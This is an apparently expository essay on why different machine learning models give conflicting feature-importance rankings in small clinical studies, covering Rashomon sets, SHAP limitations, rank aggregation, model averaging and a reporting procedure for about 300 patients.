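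No analysis of these records could recover the drug's effect, because every severely ill patient received it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) shows when permutation importance reflects a treatment's effect. The model must be the best possible predictor, and the other recorded features must account for any difference in risk between treated and untreated patients that the treatment didn't cause. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.

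Even then, importance is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Fisher and colleagues express permutation importance as model reliance, the model's error after shuffling a feature divided by its error before, so a value of 1 means no reliance. Suppose a hospital gives a drug at random to half its patients and it lowers everyone's risk of death from 30% to 20%. Shuffling the treatment raises the best possible model's squared error from 0.185 to 0.190, so its reliance on the treatment is only 1.03. The reliance would be the same if the drug raised the risk from 20% to 30%.

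### From one good model to all of them

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described how very different models can have about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses describe the same events differently. His first example was a linear equation with five variables chosen from 30. There are about 140,000 such choices, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Of the three he gave as an illustration, the first and third have one variable in common, and the second shares none with either. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with only three features and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

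Fisher and colleagues gave the set of good models a formal definition. Write F for a class of models, L(f) for a model's average error on new patients, and f_ref for a reference model chosen in advance. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error exceeds the reference model's by at most ε:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le L(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}$$

Model class reliance is the range of a feature's model reliance (MR) over this set:

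$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \text{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \text{MR}(f)\Bigr]$$

If the largest value is close to 1, no good model relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the smallest value is high, every good model in the class depends on the feature. The class can include several kinds of model, such as linear models and small trees.

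A linear example shows how wide the range can be. Three standardised features each have a true coefficient of 1, and the outcome includes noise with a variance of 1. The first two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of them. The best model uses the true coefficients and has a squared error of 1. We can count any linear model with an error of up to 1.05 as good.

Moving weight from one correlated feature to the other costs little accuracy. If their coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1, each prediction changes by half the difference between the two features. That difference has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the extra error is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is just within the limit. With coefficients b₁ and b₂, the formula for reliance on the first feature becomes

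$$\text{MR}_1 = 1+\frac{2\,b_1\,(1.9-0.9\,b_2)}{L(f)}$$

where 1.9 is the feature's covariance with the outcome. Coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 give a reliance of 5.14, and swapping them gives 1.52. To two decimal places, these are also the extremes over all the good models.

| Feature | Smallest reliance | Reliance in the best model | Largest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either correlated feature | 1.52 | 3.00 | 5.14 |
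| Independent feature | 2.48 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Both correlated features, shuffled together | 7.41 | 8.60 | 9.07 |

The best model relies equally on all three features, so it doesn't show how differently the data constrain them. One good model ranks the first correlated feature at the top and another ranks it last, but every good model relies heavily on the correlated pair. A small study could not rule out the models that rely on the features unequally, because with 100 test patients the 0.05 difference in error has a standard error of about 0.045.

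Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they studied models that predict the score for 3,373 defendants, allowing about 10% more error than the reference model. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. These ranges don't overlap, so every good model in the class relied less on race and sex than on the other features, although the amount of reliance varied considerably. After allowing for sampling error, the intervals were 1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96, which overlap slightly.

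The range depends on the class of models and on how much extra error the analyst allows. In simulations with 400 and 800 cases, Fisher and colleagues used linear models to estimate how much a curved relationship depended on each feature. Their intervals were two to four times as wide as those from refitting a single model. Under moderate curvature, the wider intervals stayed reliable while the narrower ones began to miss the true value. Under strong curvature both failed, and more data generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong answer. Fisher and colleagues left computing the range for neural networks as an open problem.

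*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) describes each good model by its reliance on all the features at once, which shows the possible combinations of importance values. Separate ranges don't show this. In the linear example, the method would show that models that rely heavily on one correlated feature rely little on the other.

### What should a ranking be true to?

Some researchers hold that an explanation only needs to describe the model in use. This makes sense for a hospital that has already installed a model. If its laboratory changes the D-dimer test, the hospital needs to know how much its own model depends on D-dimer, even if another model could have predicted equally well without it.

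But readers of a published ranking usually want to learn about patients. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. In 42.5% of them, and in 16.1% of those in leading journals, the researchers treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. The review did not cover clinical research, but the claim in the breast cancer comparison that shared top features probably reflect biology relies on the same inference.

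SHAP values can also mislead people about the model itself. Suppose a model uses only temperature and predicts an average risk of 20%. A patient at 39 °C has a predicted risk of 30%, so her SHAP value for temperature is +10 points. That value would be the same whether the model predicted 25% or 35% at 38 °C, so it doesn't show whether a lower temperature would reduce her predicted risk.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of the features, each feature gets the credit its own function would get alone. If a rule uses these credits to infer how a flexible model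 responds to a change in a feature, its worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because they respond to a change in a feature in the same way everywhere.

A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data, including five standard tables. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost all the tests, while gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. Analysts can avoid the problem by changing the patient's temperature to 38 °C, running the model again and comparing the two predictions. The results concern a model's response near one patient, so they don't invalidate mean absolute SHAP as a summary of how much a model's predictions vary with each feature.

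Another response to the disagreement is to stop explaining complicated models in medicine and use a model simple enough to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading advocate of interpretable models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that models can be both simple and accurate, contrary to Breiman's belief that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. She also argues that interpretability is useful in its own right.

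The case for using a simple model is strong in small studies. A score with five coefficients needs no explainer or background data, and a doctor can spot an implausible coefficient before anyone uses the score. A simple model often loses little or no accuracy, and in the breast cancer comparison, logistic regression was the most accurate model. When many models perform well, it is also more likely that one of them is simple.

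But other good models still exist after an analyst chooses an interpretable one. Breiman's three equations are all easy to read, yet they use different variables. He also warned that when analysts cut a logistic regression from 15 variables to four, a slight change in the data can easily lead to a different four. A doctor can see that a readable score uses neutrophils and not D-dimer, but still can't tell from it whether D-dimer predicts bleeding.

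Williamson and colleagues (2023) avoid this dependence on a chosen model by defining importance for the population. As Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, describe the approach, the importance of feature j is the increase in error when the best possible predictor has to do without it:

$$\psi(j)=R(f^*_{-j})-R(f^*)$$

Here R is the average error on new patients, f* is the best predictor that uses all the features, and f*₋ⱼ is the best one without feature j. In the linear example, the importance is 0.19 for each correlated feature, 1 for the independent one and 3.8 for the correlated pair. A forest, a boosted model and a network are then different ways to estimate the same numbers, so if they rank the features differently, at most one ranking can be correct.

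These numbers are hard to estimate from a few hundred patients. According to Paillard and colleagues, the approach's statistical guarantees require a model's typical error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of patients. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many patients. They argue that large neural networks and forests typically improve more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With 12 features, halving the error would then take more than 16,000 times as many patients. The error could shrink faster if the data have a simpler structure, but in a small study it can still dominate the estimate. So even though a shared definition means there is a correct answer, it doesn't show which model is closest to it.

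The definition also has to fit the question. In the infection example, the drug and severity each have an importance of zero, because the best predictor can use the other instead. These zeros would mislead anyone looking for a cause of death.

### Does the most accurate model have the right ranking?

Breiman advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. Many clinical studies follow a version of this advice by explaining only the model with the highest score, which may not be the best model when the test set is small.

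Suppose one model would classify 80% of future patients correctly and another 78%, and they give different labels to 14% of patients. On a test set of 100 patients, the worse model would score higher about one time in four, and the two would tie about one time in 11. For the better model to score higher 95% of the time, the test set would have to include about 950 patients, which is more than a 300-patient study has in total.

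Wang and colleagues tested how well accurate models recover the true ranking of features. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases, varying the number of features, their correlations, and the number of curved effects and interactions. They chose the best model for each dataset and compared its mean absolute SHAP ranking with the ranking from the function that generated the data. The Spearman correlation was high on average but fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases.

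When Wang and colleagues compared models of different quality on the same data, an extra 5 percentage points of accuracy raised SHAP's score for getting the direction of an effect right by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But models with similar accuracy could still rank features very differently. Wang and colleagues also compared the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were all within 3 percentage points of one another. In one dataset, a feature ranked first in one of these models and 11th out of 20 in another. Correlation between features reduced SHAP's accuracy more than any other property of the data.

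Ranking features correctly is easier in these simulations than in clinical data, because each simulated dataset had thousands of cases and the models had access to every feature that affected the outcome.

### Does agreement make a ranking right?

Agreement between models' feature rankings is better evidence that the rankings are right than accuracy alone. Across the 81 datasets, the average similarity between the SHAP rankings of the ten best models had a correlation of 0.79 with how closely SHAP matched the true ranking. The correlation was only 0.09 for how often the models gave a case the same label.

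If two rankings each have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth and their errors are independent, their correlation with each other will be roughly 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Much lower agreement means that at least one ranking has larger errors. High agreement is less conclusive, because errors that the models share also make their rankings more alike.

Models trained on the same records can share errors. Suppose the hospital in the infection example had never recorded severity. A forest, a boosted model and a network would all predict a 40% risk for treated patients and 10% for the rest. They would rank the drug first, with positive SHAP values for the patients who received it. A larger study at another hospital with the same treatment policy would give the same result, so adding patients or models would not reveal that the drug saves lives.

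In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) predicted hospital deaths using a database of more than 139,000 US intensive care patients. Their models included AdaBoost, an early form of boosting, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another both among survivors and among patients who died.

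| Model | AUC | Effect of a high temperature on the predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | Lower |
| AdaBoost | 0.863 | Lower |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | Lower |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | Higher |

The models' global importance rankings largely agreed. All except AdaBoost ranked the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, first by mean absolute SHAP, and all four ranked temperature in the top 12. But the models differed in how a high temperature affected their predictions. For one patient with a temperature of 40.6 °C, the fever was the second-strongest factor in favour of survival in both logistic regression and the random forest. In naive Bayes it was the strongest factor in favour of death, which is closer to what a doctor would expect. The patient survived, but one outcome can't show whether the fever helped.

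Logistic regression fits a straight line, so if very low temperatures are dangerous, the line has to slope towards survival as temperature rises, even in the range where fever is dangerous too. This doesn't explain the forest's result, because a forest can fit a separate effect for high fever. The association between higher temperature and survival may therefore be real in these records, perhaps because of which intensive care patients develop a fever or how doctors treat them. It could help a model predict deaths even if fever protects no one, and Stenwig and colleagues warn that SHAP values don't imply causation.

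Choosing the most accurate model would not have avoided the problem. Naive Bayes had clearly the lowest AUC, yet it was the only model in which a high fever raised the predicted risk. The database was far larger than a typical clinical study, so a shortage of patients is unlikely to explain the conflict. Agreement on global importance hid the conflict because mean absolute SHAP discards the sign. Temperature can rank highly in two models even if a fever raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other.

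## What can a small study do when its models disagree?

A study with several good models can merge their rankings rather than choose one. It can also average the models' predictions and explain the average, or report only what the models have in common. These methods treat a conflict like the one over fever very differently, and some hide it.

### Averaging the ranks

The simplest method is the Borda count, which comes from voting theory. It adds up each feature's ranks across the models and sorts the features by the total, or equivalently by the average rank. The table shows this method applied to the placenta previa study.

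| Feature | Network | Support vector machine | Gradient boosting | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound grade | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| D-dimer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Neutrophils | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Prothrombin time | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Platelets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

D-dimer's second place in the average looks secure even though its rank ranges from first to fourth. Neutrophils have nearly the same average, but their rank varies by only one place.

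The order of two features by average rank can also depend on which other features are in the list. Suppose the hospital had recorded two more clotting times, and both ranked just below prothrombin time in every model. D-dimer would rank sixth in the network and have an average rank of 3.0, behind neutrophils at 2.67, although their order within each model would not change. A study should therefore group near-duplicate features before averaging ranks.

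Tong, Ziegeler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals tissue pathology and psychosocial drivers of opioid prescription*, used a modified Borda count to combine feature rankings from models trained on the records of about 4,000 people with chronic lower back pain. They trained tree-based models for six comparisons between prescriptions, such as opioids against no medication. In each model they ranked the features with an average SHAP value above 0.01, rescaled the ranks to add up to one, and then summed each feature's rescaled ranks over the six comparisons. The year of the patient's first scan ranked first overall, which fits the tightening of opioid guidelines over the period.

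This total combines ranks for different outcomes rather than several rankings for the same outcome. Arthritis of the small joints of the spine, for example, made an anti-inflammatory drug more likely and an opioid less likely, and a summed rank can't show that difference. The rescaling also gives first place more weight in models with fewer features above the cut-off. If the top feature among k gets k points, the next k − 1 and so on, the top feature's share after rescaling is 2/(k + 1), which is 0.5 in a model with three features above the cut-off but only 0.1 in a model with 19.

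The choice of models to average matters as much as how their feature rankings are averaged. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* trained ten kinds of model on 1,600 adults but averaged ranks over only three, all boosted trees. Its rule was to use the three tree-based models with the highest AUC. For poor wellbeing, the rule should have selected the random forest (0.952) instead of the weakest boosted model (0.950). A support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar patients, also scored higher than that boosted model.

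Because the models agreed closely, the researchers concluded that their findings didn't depend on using LightGBM. The comparison supports this only for a choice among boosted trees. Even those models disagreed about working hours, which ranked fourth, ninth and third for poor wellbeing, a spread that isn't visible in the average rank of 5.33.

### Keeping only the orderings that models share

Laberge and colleagues (2023) take a more cautious approach in *Partial Order in Chaos*. As Thackshanaramana describes it, they combine the conflicting explanations of good models into a consensus partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked.

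The placenta previa rankings contain ten pairs of features, and the three models agree on the order of seven. All three put the ultrasound grade above neutrophils, neutrophils above prothrombin time, and prothrombin time above platelets. They also put D-dimer above platelets, but disagree about its order relative to the other three features. A clinician can see from the pairs, but not from the average ranks, that all the disagreement involves D-dimer.

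However, strict agreement becomes harder to reach as the number of models grows. If each model independently had a 95% chance of ordering two features correctly, three models would all be correct 86% of the time, but 100 models would all be correct less than 1% of the time. A study that refits its models many times needs a softer rule, such as keeping an ordering that holds in 90% of the refits of each model class. Few pairs of near-duplicate features would pass this rule, because their order is close to random.

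### Summarising all the good models

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) describes how much importance varies across all good models and many resampled versions of the data, which a partial order doesn't show. The method resamples the data because replacing even one observation can change an importance estimate (*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, 2024).

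The method draws B bootstrap samples and finds the Rashomon set for each one. It computes feature j's importance φ in every model in the set, and then averages the resulting distributions over the samples:

$$\widehat{\text{RID}}_j(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\text{number of models in } \mathcal{R}_b \text{ with } \phi_j\le k}{\text{number of models in } \mathcal{R}_b}$$

The result is an estimate of the share of good models in which the feature's importance is at most k. Each bootstrap sample counts equally, which matters because the number of good models can vary widely between samples. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples from one simulated dataset of 124 records and found Rashomon sets of between ten and more than ten thousand models. A variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some good models didn't rely on it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another,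 where every good model did. A researcher with only one of those samples could have reached either conclusion.

When Donnelly and colleagues wrote, decision trees were the only nonlinear models for which software could list a complete Rashomon set, so their method can't directly compare a boosted model with a network. Their theory also assumes that models with about the same errors as the true process have about the same importance values. The earlier example of the drug and severe illness breaks this assumption, because a model that uses only the drug predicts as well as possible but gives severity the wrong importance.

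### The Shapley variable importance cloud

A related method comes from clinical research. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for regression models, and *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* describes how it works for logistic regression. The analyst fits the model, randomly draws other sets of coefficients from around the fitted ones, and keeps those whose loss is no more than 5% above the minimum, until there are about 350 nearly optimal models. The analyst then computes feature importance in each model with SAGE, which divides the model's predictive performance among the features by Shapley's rule. A random-effects meta-analysis, normally used to combine separate studies, combines these results into an overall importance and a 95% interval for each feature.

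In *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the cloud on smaller samples. Their data covered 7,490 people in Singapore whose hearts had restarted after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, of whom 1,154 survived. In samples of 500, the cloud mostly identified the same important features as in the main analysis of 4,494 patients. An ordinary logistic regression consistently found only two of the 20 features significant. The cloud still performed reasonably with 250 patients but was unstable with 150, and false positives became more likely as samples shrank.

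Part of the problem may be that a 5% margin is too small for a small study. For logistic regression, the true coefficients' loss on the study's own patients typically exceeds the fitted coefficients' loss by about the number of coefficients divided by twice the number of patients. With 21 coefficients, that difference is 0.002 for 4,494 patients and 0.021 for 500. If the minimum loss is 0.3, a 5% margin is 0.015. The cloud would then comfortably include the true coefficients in the large sample but usually exclude them in the small one, where its intervals would be too narrow. A small study could widen the margin or, as Ning and colleagues suggest for very small samples, add bootstrapping.

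The cardiac arrest study also reports that a random forest ranked all six continuous variables above every categorical one, and presents this as a weakness of forests. But a forest's built-in importance measure favours features with many possible split points, so the ranking may be due to the measure rather than the forest. The cloud covers only logistic regression models, so it can show that a coefficient is uncertain, but not that a tree would use the feature differently.

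Ning, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models*, extended the method to neural networks. They trained networks with different penalties on large weights and briefly retrained them on subsets of the patients, such as a single age group. They then pooled the mean absolute SHAP values of the networks within the loss margin. They tested this on 46,318 emergency patients, so its performance with 300 patients is unknown. They acknowledge that it takes much longer than explaining one model, and each cloud still contains only one class of model.

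### Averaging predictions before explaining them

The Rashomon Importance Distribution and the Shapley cloud both compute importance in each model and then combine the results. Paillard and colleagues argue for averaging the models' predictions first and then computing the importance of the averaged model.

Their main argument concerns measures that compare prediction errors. One of these is leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, which refits the model without a feature and records how much the error grows. It estimates the population importance ψ(j) defined earlier. Apart from the noise of a limited test set, the estimate is wrong by

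$$\hat\psi(j)-\psi(j)\approx \mathcal{E}_{-j}-\mathcal{E}$$

where 𝓔 is the excess risk of the model with all the features and 𝓔₋ⱼ that of the model without feature j.

Suppose a feature's true importance is 0.010. A network with all the features has an excess risk of 0.012, and one without the feature has 0.007 because it has fewer inputs to overfit. The estimate is then 0.010 + 0.007 − 0.012 = 0.005, half the true value. Averaging the estimates from ten such networks still gives about 0.005, because they all underestimate the importance for the same reason. If averaging the networks' predictions instead cuts both excess risks by 60%, the estimate becomes 0.010 + 0.0028 − 0.0048 = 0.008.

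Averaging predictions reduces excess risk because of Jensen's inequality. For squared error and other convex losses, the error of an average prediction can't be larger than the average error of the individual predictions. For squared error the difference is exactly the spread of the predictions:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(f_b-f^*)^2=(\bar f-f^*)^2+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(f_b-\bar f)^2$$

If a patient's true risk is 30% and two models predict 20% and 50%, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025. The average prediction, 35%, has a squared error of 0.0025.

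Jensen's inequality doesn't by itself guarantee a better importance estimate, because the estimate depends on the difference between two excess risks. If both were 0.010, they would cancel and the original estimate would be right. Averaging might then lower them to 0.004 and 0.006, which would introduce an error of 0.002.

Paillard and colleagues derive that averaging B models whose outputs have a correlation of ρ should multiply the importance error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B. For ten models, that factor is 0.55 if the correlation is 0.5 and 0.91 if it is 0.9, so averaging helps most when the models are varied. The formula is probably too optimistic, because averaging removes only errors that vary from model to model, and the proof drops the systematic errors that all the models share. Dropping them is valid only if they are equally large with and without the feature.

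### How well it worked

The experiments support the method better than the proof does. Paillard and colleagues simulated three nonlinear functions with 20 features and as much noise as signal. Over 100 random repetitions with 512 cases and networks of more than 3,500 parameters, they compared explaining the averaged model with averaging the separate models' importances. Explaining the averaged model gave smaller errors in LOCO importance on all three functions and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging the importances sometimes gave less variable results between repetitions, but a larger systematic error outweighed this. The rankings from averaged models also agreed better across cross-validation folds.

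The advantage was larger when the models were trained on bootstrap samples of the cases than when they differed only in their random seeds. A small study should therefore resample its patients as well as change the seed.

The test closest to a clinical study used the activity of 50 genes to identify tumour subtypes in 572 patients with breast cancer. Earlier research had linked ten of the genes to the subtypes, and the researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 among the patients to make them uninformative. Averaging ten networks, or ten logistic regressions, placed more of the ten known genes near the top than averaging the importances did. But shuffling also removed any correlation between the known genes and the other 40, and near-duplicate features are a large part of the difficulty in real clinical data.

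Paillard and colleagues predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. They kept the 50 proteins out of 2,922 that were most strongly related to body mass index and trained ten LightGBM models. The averaged model explained 62% of the variation, while the individual models explained 54% on average. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, had high importance both in the averaged model and when the individual models' importances were averaged. Two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors stood out clearly only in the averaged model, and their averaged importances were hard to distinguish from zero.

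Some of that eight-point gain may come from weak models in the set, because the learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 1 and a rate of 1 often overfits. A single well-tuned model might have come closer to 62%. No one knows the true importance of each protein, though the two binding proteins have a plausible biological role.

Averaging predictions also helped a tabular foundation model. On the three simulated functions with 512 records, Paillard and colleagues gave TabICL ten bootstrap samples and averaged its predictions. This produced substantially smaller importance errors than averaging the importances. Both methods identified the relevant features almost perfectly, so averaging predictions made the importance values more accurate but changed little about which features looked relevant.

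Each average in these experiments combined models of only one class, so the evidence doesn't directly cover averaging a forest with a network. Jensen's inequality still applies to such a mixture, but it only guarantees that the average's loss is no higher than the mean loss of its members, so the average can still do worse than the best member. Suppose a forest has an excess risk of 0.004 and a network 0.020, and their errors are uncorrelated. For squared error, averaging their predictions gives an excess risk of (0.004 + 0.020)/4 = 0.006, which is half their mean of 0.012 but worse than the forest alone. Averaging across model classes makes sense mainly when the classes predict about equally well.

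### The gain depends on the measure

Paillard and colleagues found that averaging models made LOCO and SAGE importances much more accurate but did little for permutation importance, whether ordinary or conditional. Permutation importance compares one model's errors before and after shuffling a feature, so most of the model's excess risk cancels. In the simulations, the averaged models predicted much better than the individual ones, but their permutation importances were hardly more accurate.

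Their analysis of ordinary permutation assumes that all combinations of feature values can occur, but near-duplicate features make some combinations impossible. In the earlier example with three copies of a measurement, suppose one refit puts the whole coefficient of 6 on the first copy and another puts it on the second. The first copy's permutation importance is 72 in one model and 0 in the other, an average of 36. Averaging the models instead gives coefficients of 3, 3 and 0, so the first copy's importance is 2 × 3² = 18. Shuffling the copies as a group gives 72 whether the importances or the models are averaged.

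For SHAP values, the order of the steps makes no difference. In the formula for a SHAP value, v(S) is an average prediction. For an averaged model it is therefore the average of the individual models' v(S). The formula multiplies differences in v(S) by fixed weights and adds them up, so

$$\phi_j(\bar f)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_j(f_b)$$

for every patient and feature. Paillard and colleagues make the same argument for Integrated Gradients. The equality requires the same background data for all the models, exact SHAP values, and averaging on the scale that the analyst explains. If two models predict risks of 10% and 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 30%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 25%.

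Mean absolute SHAP discards the sign of each feature's effect. Suppose a fever lowers a patient's predicted risk by 4 points in a random forest and raises it by 4 points in naive Bayes, while reduced consciousness adds 3 points in both. Averaging the absolute values gives fever 4 and consciousness 3, so fever ranks first. Averaging the predictions first gives fever 0 and consciousness 3. Neither ranking shows that the models disagree about direction, so the study has to report directions separately.

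The same cancellation can be useful when it removes noise. If ten networks give an uninformative feature SHAP values of random sign, averaging the signed values before taking absolute values shrinks the feature's importance by a factor of about three, while a feature with a consistent effect keeps its full importance. The reduction is smaller in practice because networks trained on the same patients learn some of the same chance patterns.

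### A reliability score for one patient

Combining models produces a ranking for the whole dataset, but a doctor may want to know whether to trust the explanation for one patient. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, which is the average Spearman correlation between the models' SHAP values for that patient. For k models that give the patient the same label, it is

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_i(x),\phi_j(x)\bigr)$$

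Thackshanaramana tested the score by computing it from four models and checking the explanation from a fifth. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5, which is hardly better than chance. Thackshanaramana suggests reporting explanations that score above 0.7 and flagging those below 0.5 as uncertain, but acknowledges that the thresholds come from the same data as the test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

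A more serious problem is the choice of models. Four were tree ensembles and one was a logistic regression, so six of the ten pairs compare trees with trees. If the trees correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.35 with logistic regression, the score is (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.35)/10 = 0.71. The explanation would then count as reliable under the rule, even though the linear model gives a very different one. The 89.2% has the same bias, because the fifth model was a tree ensemble in four of the five possible tests. The three boosted models in the mental health study would bias a score even further towards tree rankings.

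A fairer score would use one averaged model from each class, so that three boosted variants count once. In the example, the score for trees and logistic regression would fall from 0.71 to about 0.35. The new score would still not detect errors that all the models share.

### A procedure for about 300 patients

The following steps combine the most useful parts of these methods. The numbers of refits and background patients are reasonable but untested starting points.

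1. **Group correlated features before looking at any ranking.** Decide on the groups with a clinician, and treat each group as a single feature when computing SHAP. If 12 features form eight groups, the number of subsets falls from 4,096 to 256, which makes exact values practical.

2. **Choose one model from each class.** Penalised logistic regression, one tree ensemble and a small neural network would be a balanced set. Adding two more boosted models would mostly give tree rankings more weight.

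3. **Refit every class on resampled patients.** Draw 200 bootstrap samples and use a new seed each time. Repeat the tuning within each sample, and keep copies of the same patient in the same tuning fold so that no model is tested on someone it was trained on.

4. **Check accuracy on the patients left out.** Each bootstrap sample omits about 110 of the 300. If a class predicts clearly worse than the others, leave it out of any average and say so.

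5. **Fix the explainer and the scale.** Use the same background patients, output scale and explained patients for all 600 models. With 50 background patients, 100 explained patients and eight groups, exact values take 1.28 million predictions per model.

6. **Compare the classes with their own refits.** Calculate the rank correlation between refits of the same class and between refits of different classes, always using models from different bootstrap samples. The first gives the refit baseline against which to judge the second.

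7. **Average the signed SHAP values within each class.** Do this patient by patient, and take absolute values afterwards. Combine the classes only if they predict about equally well and the previous step found no clear difference between them.

8. **Report rank ranges and directions.** For each feature or group, give the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks in each class, and state whether high values raise or lower the predicted risk.

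The next table shows what the last step might look like for the placenta previa study, using invented ranges.

| Feature | Boosted trees | Network | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound grade | 1–2 | 1–2 | Near the top in both |
| D-dimer | 1–2 | 3–5 | The two classes differ |
| Neutrophils | 3–4 | 1–4 | Order uncertain |
| Prothrombin time | 3–4 | 2–5 | Order uncertain |
| Platelets | 4–5 | 4–5 | Near the bottom in both |

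If D-dimer's range in the network were 1–5, the study would have no good evidence that the model classes treat it differently. If the ranges don't overlap, the next step is to plot each model's predicted risk against D-dimer, because the plots would show a threshold or curve that only one class can fit.

Researchers can include these results in their existing report on the model. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the reporting guidance for clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning. Besides the items in that guidance, a paper should name the importance measure, the explainer and its software version, the background data, the output scale and the patients whose predictions were explained. It should also list the feature groups and the number of refits, and publish the code, which shows any settings left at their defaults.
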